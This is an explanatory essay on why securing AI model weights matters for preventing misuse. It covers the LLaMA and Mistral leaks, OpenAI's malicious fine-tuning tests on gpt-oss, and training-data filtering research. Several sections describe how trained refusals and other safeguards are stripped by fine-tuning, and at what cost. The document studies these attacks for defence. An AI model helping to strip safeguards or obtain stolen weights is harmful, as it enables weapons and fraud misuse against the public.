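# Model weight security as the linchpin of preventing AI misuse

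## Why stolen weights would undo misuse safeguards

Model weight security means protecting a trained AI model's weights from theft and unauthorised copying. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some AI safety researchers therefore regard weight security as a precondition for preventing misuse, in which people deliberately use an obedient model to cause harm. In their view, training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and monitoring customers for signs of misuse would achieve little if a criminal group or foreign intelligence service could copy the weights.

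### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them arithmetically with its weights through many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts billions of weights until the predictions are good, which is expensive. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, is much cheaper. Fine-tuning is further training on a finished model, and it can add or remove behaviours at a small fraction of the original training cost.

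Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) costs less than half a cent. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures date from early 2024, but the argument depends only on the large gap between the two costs.

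Nevo and his co-authors at RAND write that a thief would need two things besides the weights. One is computing power for inference, on machines that can hold a file terabytes in size. The other is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. Training data is also hard to guard, because much of it comes from public sources or from commercial sellers who will sell to others. The weights are large, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file, so a company has some chance of preventing their theft. The RAND team chose to study weights because they are the most valuable component and one of the easier ones to defend.

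### Serving a model and handing it over

When a company serves a model, the weights stay on machines it controls, and those machines run the inference and return answers to customers' requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a range of access. Some models can't be queried by any outsider, some can be used only through an application, some can be queried by other software, and some can be fine-tuned by customers on the company's own servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for users to download and run themselves. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home,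 while others control your dealings with it.

Theft moves a model from the first arrangement to the second. Its effect on a safeguard depends on where the safeguard is implemented. Bengio and colleagues distinguish measures that developers build into the model's parameters from external ones that act while the model is running.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | How it works | After someone copies the weights |
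|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Outside | Separate software screens requests and answers | Stays on the developer's servers |
| Monitoring of users | Outside | The developer looks for signs of malicious use | Stays behind; the developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Outside | The developer cuts off a customer it has caught | There is no account to close |
| Trained refusals | Inside | Human feedback and practice attacks teach the model to decline | Travels with the copy; the thief can try to train it away |
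| Unlearning | Inside | Further training suppresses knowledge of a dangerous subject | Travels with the copy; the thief can try to restore the knowledge |
| Data curation | Inside | The developer removes dangerous material before training | Travels with the copy; the thief has to supply what is missing |

Developers combine these measures because each one can fail. If a user gets past a hosted model's trained refusals, the output filter may still block the response, and a reviewer may notice the account after an hour of failed attempts. Someone with a stolen copy faces only the measures built into the model and can make unlimited attempts unobserved. Even if the trained refusals survive the theft intact, they protect less than before because the other layers no longer back them up.

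### The argument and its premises

Laid out in steps, the case for weight security as the linchpin runs as follows.

1. The main danger from advanced AI is people who direct obedient models to do harm.
2. A developer's safeguards bind only those who reach the model through the developer.
3. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it is out.
4. It follows that the other safeguards work only for as long as the weights stay where they are, and the protection of the weights caps the value of all the rest.

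In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that monitoring of the service stops mattering after a theft because the thief runs the model independently. Guardrails trained into the model also stop mattering, he said, because people know how to fine-tune them away. Similarly, according to the RAND study, whoever compromises the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

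Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, reached a wider audience with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on 4 June 2024. In its chapter *lock down the labs*, he describes an AI model as just a large file of numbers on a server and writes that protective measures "are for naught" if a terrorist or a rogue state can steal it. His main subject is competition between the United States and China. The manuscript also rests on a forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI at or above human level across knowledge work, was a few years off. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the assumptions behind that forecast needed more scrutiny. The point about theft and safeguards does not depend on the forecast, because it applies whenever a model becomes dangerous enough.

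Bengio and colleagues write, more guardedly, that stolen weights would pose risks like those of openly released ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A company that plans to publish its weights can first test what happens when someone retrains the model for harm, and hold the model back if the result is bad, whereas one that means to keep its weights private has less reason to prepare the model for use outside its control. They add that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution. They also record no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In November 2026, however, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had reached incomplete weights belonging to some customers, as the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) wrote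 in *警惕AI資安風險*.

The first premise limits the argument's scope. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Securing the weights does not prevent job losses. It may well help against a model that escapes control, and Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence there too, but that argument rests on different premises.

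The argument depends most on its second premise, that the safeguards do not survive theft, which combines two claims. Filters, monitoring and bans do not survive because they are software and staff that the thief did not take. Trained refusals fail only if removing them takes little effort and leaves the model's abilities intact. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that both conditions hold in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others. Researchers have removed such safeguards, they write, with relatively few training examples while keeping the model's full capabilities. By contrast, they say, clever prompts may make a served model behave badly for a while but never give the attacker an unconstrained copy to pass around. Experiments will have to show how well better training methods resist removal, and the argument weakens to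 the extent that any safeguard inside the model holds.

The evidence that releasing weights is irreversible comes from models that developers released on purpose. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view, and treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread irreversibly once the weights are out. The safeguards on a copy are also hard to repair. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards of a served model, the company can fix it for every user at once, but the holder of a copy can decline the update. A secret theft may be worse still, because a developer who does not know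 of the copy will not warn anyone about it.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how strongly the conclusion follows if the premises hold. The numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing. Let H be the harm that would result if everyone had unrestricted access to some dangerous model. Suppose the developer's safeguards remove 99% of that harm as long as the weights are safe, and suppose the chance of theft is 10%. If there is no theft, harm is 0.01H. If there is one, harm is H. The expected harm is then

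$$0.9 \times 0.01H + 0.1 \times H = 0.109H$$

Theft accounts for 0.1H of this total, or about 92%. If the developer improved its safeguards tenfold, so that they removed 99.9% of the harm, the total would fall only to about 0.101H, because the improvement would reduce only the smaller share, the harm that occurs without theft. Halving the chance of theft while keeping the original safeguards would reduce the total to about 0.06H.

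More generally, write *p* for the chance of theft and *r* for the share of harm that gets past the safeguards while the weights are secure. Expected harm is

$$H\,[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,] = H\,[\,1 - (1-p)(1-r)\,]$$

The first form shows that harm never drops below *pH*, however small *r* becomes. The second form gives less support to the linchpin claim, because *p* and *r* enter it in the same way, so weak safeguards also limit the value of weight security. Whether to spend the next dollar on weight security or on safeguards depends on which is currently worse and what each improvement costs.

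| Chance of theft | Share of harm the safeguards stop | Expected harm | Part due to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.109H | 92% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.101H | 99% |
| 5% | 99% | 0.060H | 84% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.020H | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.550H | 18% |

If safeguards stop 99% of harm, theft is the larger problem whenever its chance exceeds about 1%, but if they stop only half, a 10% chance of theft accounts for a minor part of the total. The real value of *r* is unknown. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still fairly often, and that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is limited. The argument therefore gets stronger as safeguards improve, and a developer with poor safeguards cannot use it to justify leaving them poor.

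The 10% is also an assumption, but in the same interview Nevo gave a calculation to suggest that such a figure is not necessarily too high. If 50 employees can read the full weights and the head of the company is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. The calculation is a poor forecast because it treats the 50 as independent and assumes that anyone willing to steal the weights would succeed, but it is still a good reason to let fewer people read them.

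The one-off calculation leaves out how the risk of theft accumulates over time. A company can close a hole in a served model's safeguards, but a theft is permanent, so the chance that the weights have been stolen can only rise. A steady 10% chance of theft each year would come to about 27% over three years.

The example depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the thief uses or spreads the model as freely as the public would, so a theft causes all of H. A gang that posts the file on the internet might cause nearly that much harm. An intelligence service that wants the model for its own laboratories has reason to keep it from everybody else, and the harm could then be much smaller or of another kind. If a theft caused a tenth of H, its contribution would drop from 0.1H to 0.01H, about the same as the 0.009H that gets past the safeguards. Aschenbrenner is less hopeful. He writes that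 if bad actors can steal the model, whatever new weapons of mass destruction a superintelligent system could invent would rapidly spread to dozens of rogue states, but he asserts this more than he argues for it.

The other assumption is that nothing equivalent is available elsewhere. If a comparable open-weight model already exists, most of H will happen with or without a theft, and a theft adds only the remainder. RAND's study leaves out published models for this reason, since guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download has no value.

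H should also be harm net of any good that free access does. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against AI-equipped attackers need models of comparable ability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reported. Whoever is right about publishing weights, the companies' argument applies poorly to theft, because a thief who keeps the model private gives an attacker its abilities without helping defenders.

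### What "linchpin" can mean

People who call weight security the linchpin of misuse prevention may be making any of three claims, and the argument supports them unequally.

Calling weight security the linchpin may mean that it is necessary because the other safeguards fail without it. This is the claim the premises support, for models that are dangerous and have no public equivalent. Even for these models, necessity is a matter of degree. Expected harm falls steadily as the chance of theft falls, so a defence that stops criminals but would not stop a major intelligence service is still useful. The forum post *implications of the ai security gap* makes this point while conceding that AI companies are far from having security that would withstand a state. RAND's scale of five security levels uses the same idea, with each level matched to a stronger class of attacker.

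Securing the weights is not enough to prevent misuse. If the chance of theft in the formula is zero but the safeguards are removed, expected harm is the whole of H, because the company itself is serving a dangerous model to anyone who pays. In defining their scope, Nevo and his co-authors list the misuse of legitimate access and planning for the aftermath of a theft among the matters that also need attention. Gekker and colleagues propose tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights, but call it "not a complete solution on its own", partly because an attacker can train a second model on the first one's answers without touching the file. An intruder might also damage or alter the model instead of stealing it, and according to the same forum post, sabotage alone could be enough for a catastrophe.

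The last reading is that weight security is the most important thing to work on. We can't use the formula to rank it against other work without real values for theft, safeguards and costs. Some people do believe something close to this reading. A compilation by 80,000 Hours, *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), opens with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explaining why information security could be the issue humanity's future depends on, though information security covers much more than weights.

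Expert opinion does not settle it either. Gekker and colleagues asked participants from industry, government and civil society to score possible security projects, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. Hardware that shields weights and other sensitive components while they are in use ranked fourth, and the tamper-resistant module eighth. Because participants scored only security projects, the results don't show how weight security compares with other safeguards, such as better filters. Several of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit if companies followed the advice. They disclose this, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed with the conflict in mind.

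In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind the next generation of models, needed the strongest protection years before weights did, and that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. That judgement follows from his concern with national advantage, since a stolen model loses its competitive value as soon as a better one appears. Nevo was asked whether the next generation of models would make a theft pointless. He answered that he worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible, and that they could still do so even if the company had a more capable model a few months later.

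## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

In March 2023 Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that it was sharing with approved researchers. A week after the company began taking applications, anyone could download the weights. The case tests the premise that nobody can recall weights once they have leaked. It also shows how a company can lose control of its weights, apparently without being hacked.

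### Release to researchers

Meta's announcement of 24 February 2023, *Introducing LLaMA*, invited academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories to apply for access to the model. Meta would decide each application separately, and a noncommercial licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta shared the complete files because it argued that outsiders could not work out why large models go wrong without full access to one.

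*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models in four sizes. In the table, a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The file sizes are calculated from the number of weights.

| Model | Weights | GPU-hours to train | File at 16 bits per weight | File at 4 bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
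| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 82,432 | 13 GB | 3.4 GB | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 135,168 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 530,432 | 65 GB | 16 GB | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1,022,362 | 130 GB | 33 GB | 63.4% |

On Meta's own tests, the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. The largest model was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described in published papers. Touvron and his co-authors tested it for toxic language, stereotypes and false statements, but conceded that these tests were not enough to understand its risks.

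### How the weights got out

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the LLaMA models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so no central server has to hold it. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, published by James Vincent on 8 March, reported that the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* said this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

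The most likely explanation for the leak is that somebody who had received the files from Meta passed them on. Nobody has reported a break-in at Meta, but one remains possible, since the company would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. Its public statement said only that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process". Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread the model, said in an interview transcript he posted as shawwn that he had got his own copy from Facebook.

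If so, Meta's arrangement had a weakness that server security could not have fixed. Each approved researcher got a complete copy of the weights on a machine that Meta did not control, with a licence as the main restraint. Keeping the weights secret therefore depended on every recipient being careful and willing to comply.

Nevo's arithmetic about trusted employees also applies to the recipients in a research programme, who are far more numerous. If each recipient has a 99% chance of never letting the file out, the chance of a leak is about 50% with 69 recipients and above 99% with 500. Even if each is 99.9% reliable, the chance reaches 50% with about 700 recipients. Vetting people more carefully helps, but a programme meant to reach researchers around the world will keep adding recipients. An employee who steals weights exploits the same kind of trust, but the employer runs the machines and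 can monitor what leaves them.

### Laptops and Alpaca

LLaMA continued whatever text it received, and nobody had yet trained it to hold a conversation, so downloading it did not give an ordinary person a chatbot. It also needed powerful hardware. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using it, and that most people could not run the largest version.

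For the smaller versions, that constraint lasted about a week. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, wrote llama.cpp, which runs the models on consumer machines through quantisation, storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. On 11 March, eight days after the torrent appeared, the blogger Simon Willison (2023) reported that he had LLaMA-7B working on his MacBook from a 4-gigabyte file. In his original notes, which Willison later quoted, Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening". However, LLaMA-7B was the weakest of the four models, scoring 35% on an exam where guessing gets 25%.

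Two days later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford dealt with the other obstacle in *Alpaca*, turning LLaMA-7B into a model that follows instructions for less than $600. They used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on this collection for three hours on eight graphics processors, for under $100. In a blind comparison, five of the authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the developers were the judges, and the team warned that it might be limited in scale and diversity.

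Alpaca may not have been a product of the leak. The team treated Meta's licence as binding and asked the company for guidance before releasing any weights. But they published their recipe, data and code, which anyone with the leaked weights could use. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors, or 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 of the GPU time Meta had used to train the 7B model. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was still the bottleneck. The leak had therefore given away the base model, which was the expensive part, and left only fine-tuning, which a student could afford.

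The Stanford team's public demo of Alpaca had a content filter and a watermark that could help others recognise the model's output. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get round both once they had the weights or trained a similar model themselves. The team shut the demo down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter. The code stayed up, and by 2 April more than 2,400 users had copied it on GitHub. One spinoff could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55.

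### Why takedowns could not undo it

Meta tried to get its files removed. At Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, staff member osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for one page to be removed for copyright infringement. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a repository under Presser's account name. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 copies that users had made of the repository.

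That was a lot for one letter to achieve, but it came 17 days after the torrent. A copyright notice works on a company with an address and a legal department, but it doesn't remove files from private hard disks. As long as some of the people who downloaded LLaMA keep sharing it, others can get it from them. To reverse the leak, Meta would have had to find every copy, and it couldn't even count them.

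After the leak, Meta told the press that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

### The senators' letter and the record of misuse

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and had prepared for it poorly. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from somebody's son begging for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the files spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers query the model on its own servers instead. Hosting the model this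 way would have kept the weights within Meta, but denied researchers the full access that Meta thought they needed. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming the company's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the misuse they could cite was modest. People had used LLaMA to generate Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. The senators also cited Alpaca, which had given out false information before Stanford withdrew it.

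In *‘RedPilled AI’*, Daniel Siegel (2023) studied posts on 4chan and found that within two weeks of the leak, users there had altered LLaMA to produce antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others made chatbots that acted out racial and political stereotypes, or wrote graphic scenes of violence. He also describes an uncensored model, free to download, that could advise people on how to join the Islamic State.

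This is real misuse, but the evidence has gaps. Much of it consists of screenshots by anonymous posters, and Siegel notes that nobody knew how the models behind them had been trained. Some of the chatbots ran on Character.AI, a hosted service, so they did not use the leaked weights. Siegel also repeats users' claims that they bypassed LLaMA's built-in safety features, which is hard to reconcile with the senators' finding that it had hardly any. None of these accounts connects the model to an attack, an injury or a large theft, but they end in June 2023, three months after the leak, so they cannot rule out later harm.

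### Harmless, or merely lucky?

After the leak, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were doubtful, writing that people had long warned of a wave of malicious use of language models but there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count student cheating or AI-written spam sites, because nobody intends these to cause harm. Others pointed out to The Verge that developers had already published comparably complex models without much damage.

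The sceptics have the better evidence on harm. LLaMA was too weak to help much with anything catastrophic. After some instruction training, its largest version scored 68.9% on MMLU, which Touvron and colleagues described as still far from the leading score of 77.4%, held by an OpenAI model. GPT-4 came out the same month and was better still. In the earlier formula, the chance of theft had become 1, but the damage stayed small because H, the harm that unrestricted access could do, was small.

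But this is a fact about one model from early 2023, and it offers no reassurance about a more dangerous one. The leak was irreversible because LLaMA spread by torrent, which can carry any model's files regardless of how capable the model is. A frontier model of several terabytes would spread more slowly than LLaMA's 130 gigabytes, and fewer people could run it. Governments would presumably also pursue people sharing a dangerous model harder than Meta pursued hobbyists. These differences might limit how far the copies spread, especially in the first days, but I would be surprised if anyone could recover them all.

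Biderman thought the leak would also damage trust between companies and the academics they share models with, and make future releases harder for everyone. If she is right, even the leak of a harmless model can reduce outside scrutiny of later ones.

### The Mistral leak

Ten months later, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in much the same way. On about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported on 31 January that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model.

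In this case, the company itself said that an employee of an authorized recipient leaked the file, which is probably also how LLaMA leaked. A watermark can help show whose copy leaked, which may deter others, but it cannot retrieve the copy. Mensch did not seem to want it back. He commented on the page where the files were posted, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article.

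The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral's leaked model mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the company had published, in early community tests. On one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4.

RAND cites these two leaks when it counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, but it doesn't say which one is arguable. Mistral's seems more likely, since Mensch called the model old and said the company had distributed it "quite openly". Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, which is consistent with RAND's count if a recipient passing on a file is considered a leak and not a theft.

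### What LLaMA leaves untested

LLaMA is poor evidence on whether safeguards still work after a model's weights leak, because it had so few safeguards. Touvron and colleagues describe no training to refuse harmful requests, and the senators' example suggests that the model had no meaningful training of this kind. The 4chan users who got hateful text out of it were therefore not defeating a serious attempt to prevent that.

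Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 cut short the period in which the leak's effects could be observed separately. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts that Meta made Llama 2's weights widely available while promising to restrict access to its unreleased frontier models to staff whose jobs required it. The model that leaked from Mistral was a retrained Llama 2. After the July release, anyone who wanted to misuse a Meta model could legally download a newer one, so any later harm would be weak evidence about the effects of the leak.

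## What safeguards survive when someone else holds the weights

Testing whether safeguards would survive a theft requires trying hard to remove them from a model that has serious ones. OpenAI did this in 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, a family of two language models. Its staff trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in areas useful for biological and cyber attacks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI was preparing for a public release, but the results are also relevant to theft, since an attacker can do the same things to stolen weights as to downloaded ones.

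### Filters and bans

Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model. After finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. CBS News noted that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard got past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous material on weapons. Mindgard says it alerted Moonshot, but Moonshot could not see the same attack on a private copy.

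### Refusals

Wallace and colleagues removed the trained refusals from gpt-oss by training it further. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and, after some adjustment, did as well on general benchmarks as before.

Evidence suggests that removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes few resources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that even safeguards designed to resist retraining fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term for such versions. Some are presumably near-duplicates, but making one evidently doesn't require a laboratory. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI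 Risk Management Framework*, published in late 2026, states that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when somebody fine-tunes, edits or compresses the model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that attackers can remove a model's refusals without having its weights. Researchers have done so with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sells. That weakens the case for treating open weights as the only problem. However, the altered model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can inspect the training examples, screen the answers and close the account.

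### What OpenAI's simulated attacker gained

Removing refusals gives a thief access to the abilities the model already has. Wallace and colleagues also tested how much ability an attacker could add. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

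They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Laboratory know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
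| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Breaking into prepared systems | Worse | No comparison |
| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks on a simulated network | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

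Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and OpenAI released it.

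The margin looks thinner on four other biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these tests, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. OpenAI also had a more worrying model than o3, ChatGPT Agent, which it had treated as High in biology in July 2025.

In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. If that pattern holds for other models, a thief can't easily make a stolen model much more capable than its developer did. But a thief who takes a model already above the High threshold doesn't need to. OpenAI could justify releasing gpt-oss because the model was too weak to add much danger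 even without its refusals, and a company guarding a much stronger model can't rely on the same defence.

### What the study could not test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine (METR, 2025). One recommendation, which METR considered urgent, was to set out clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the text, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

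OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined adversary. This omission matters more for theft than for this release, because a state that stole a frontier model could spend far more than seven figures on retraining it.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons their tests may have understated the worst case. Their training data was small and contained no real zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't know about. They gave the model simple tools and did not try training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack, and they ran no laboratory trial with novices. However, they also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

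Better-funded testing would help, but a failed attack doesn't prove that others would fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats rigorously estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Knowledge left out of training

A thief can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. OpenAI partly applied this safeguard to gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from its training data and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The halving made no visible difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, did about as well as gpt-oss on both general and biology tests.

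O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtered more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed any document containing two or more terms they had listed as associated with biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents, and the models showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

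Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had left out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

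Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking could block this, so it complements filtering, but no defence they tried withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

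O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document can read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. That is fair for looking up a single fact, but less reassuring for a frontier model that could combine hundreds of papers into a plan. An experiment that gives a small model one passage at a time can't settle how much a frontier model would add.

The cost of 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle either. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor, and costs around $50. If the cost rises in proportion to model size, the same attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000.

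Both teams think the data could be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it is only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous data. Making a truly hazardous collection would require experts who know what to include. Filtering the training data may therefore stop a thief who has money but lacks those experts.

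O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse. Fraud and harassment don't require rare facts, so a stolen model could help with them no matter what its developer had filtered out.

### Stronger filters in 2026

Later experiments have made missing knowledge harder to restore, though mostly on small models and harmless subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.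 Restoring the ability took 13 times as many tokens as defeating a leading unlearning method.

As well as filtering the data, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeatedly trained the model, during its main training, to do worse on a sample of the removed documents. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in the original training. This figure isn't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because *DETER* measured how well the model predicts medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions.

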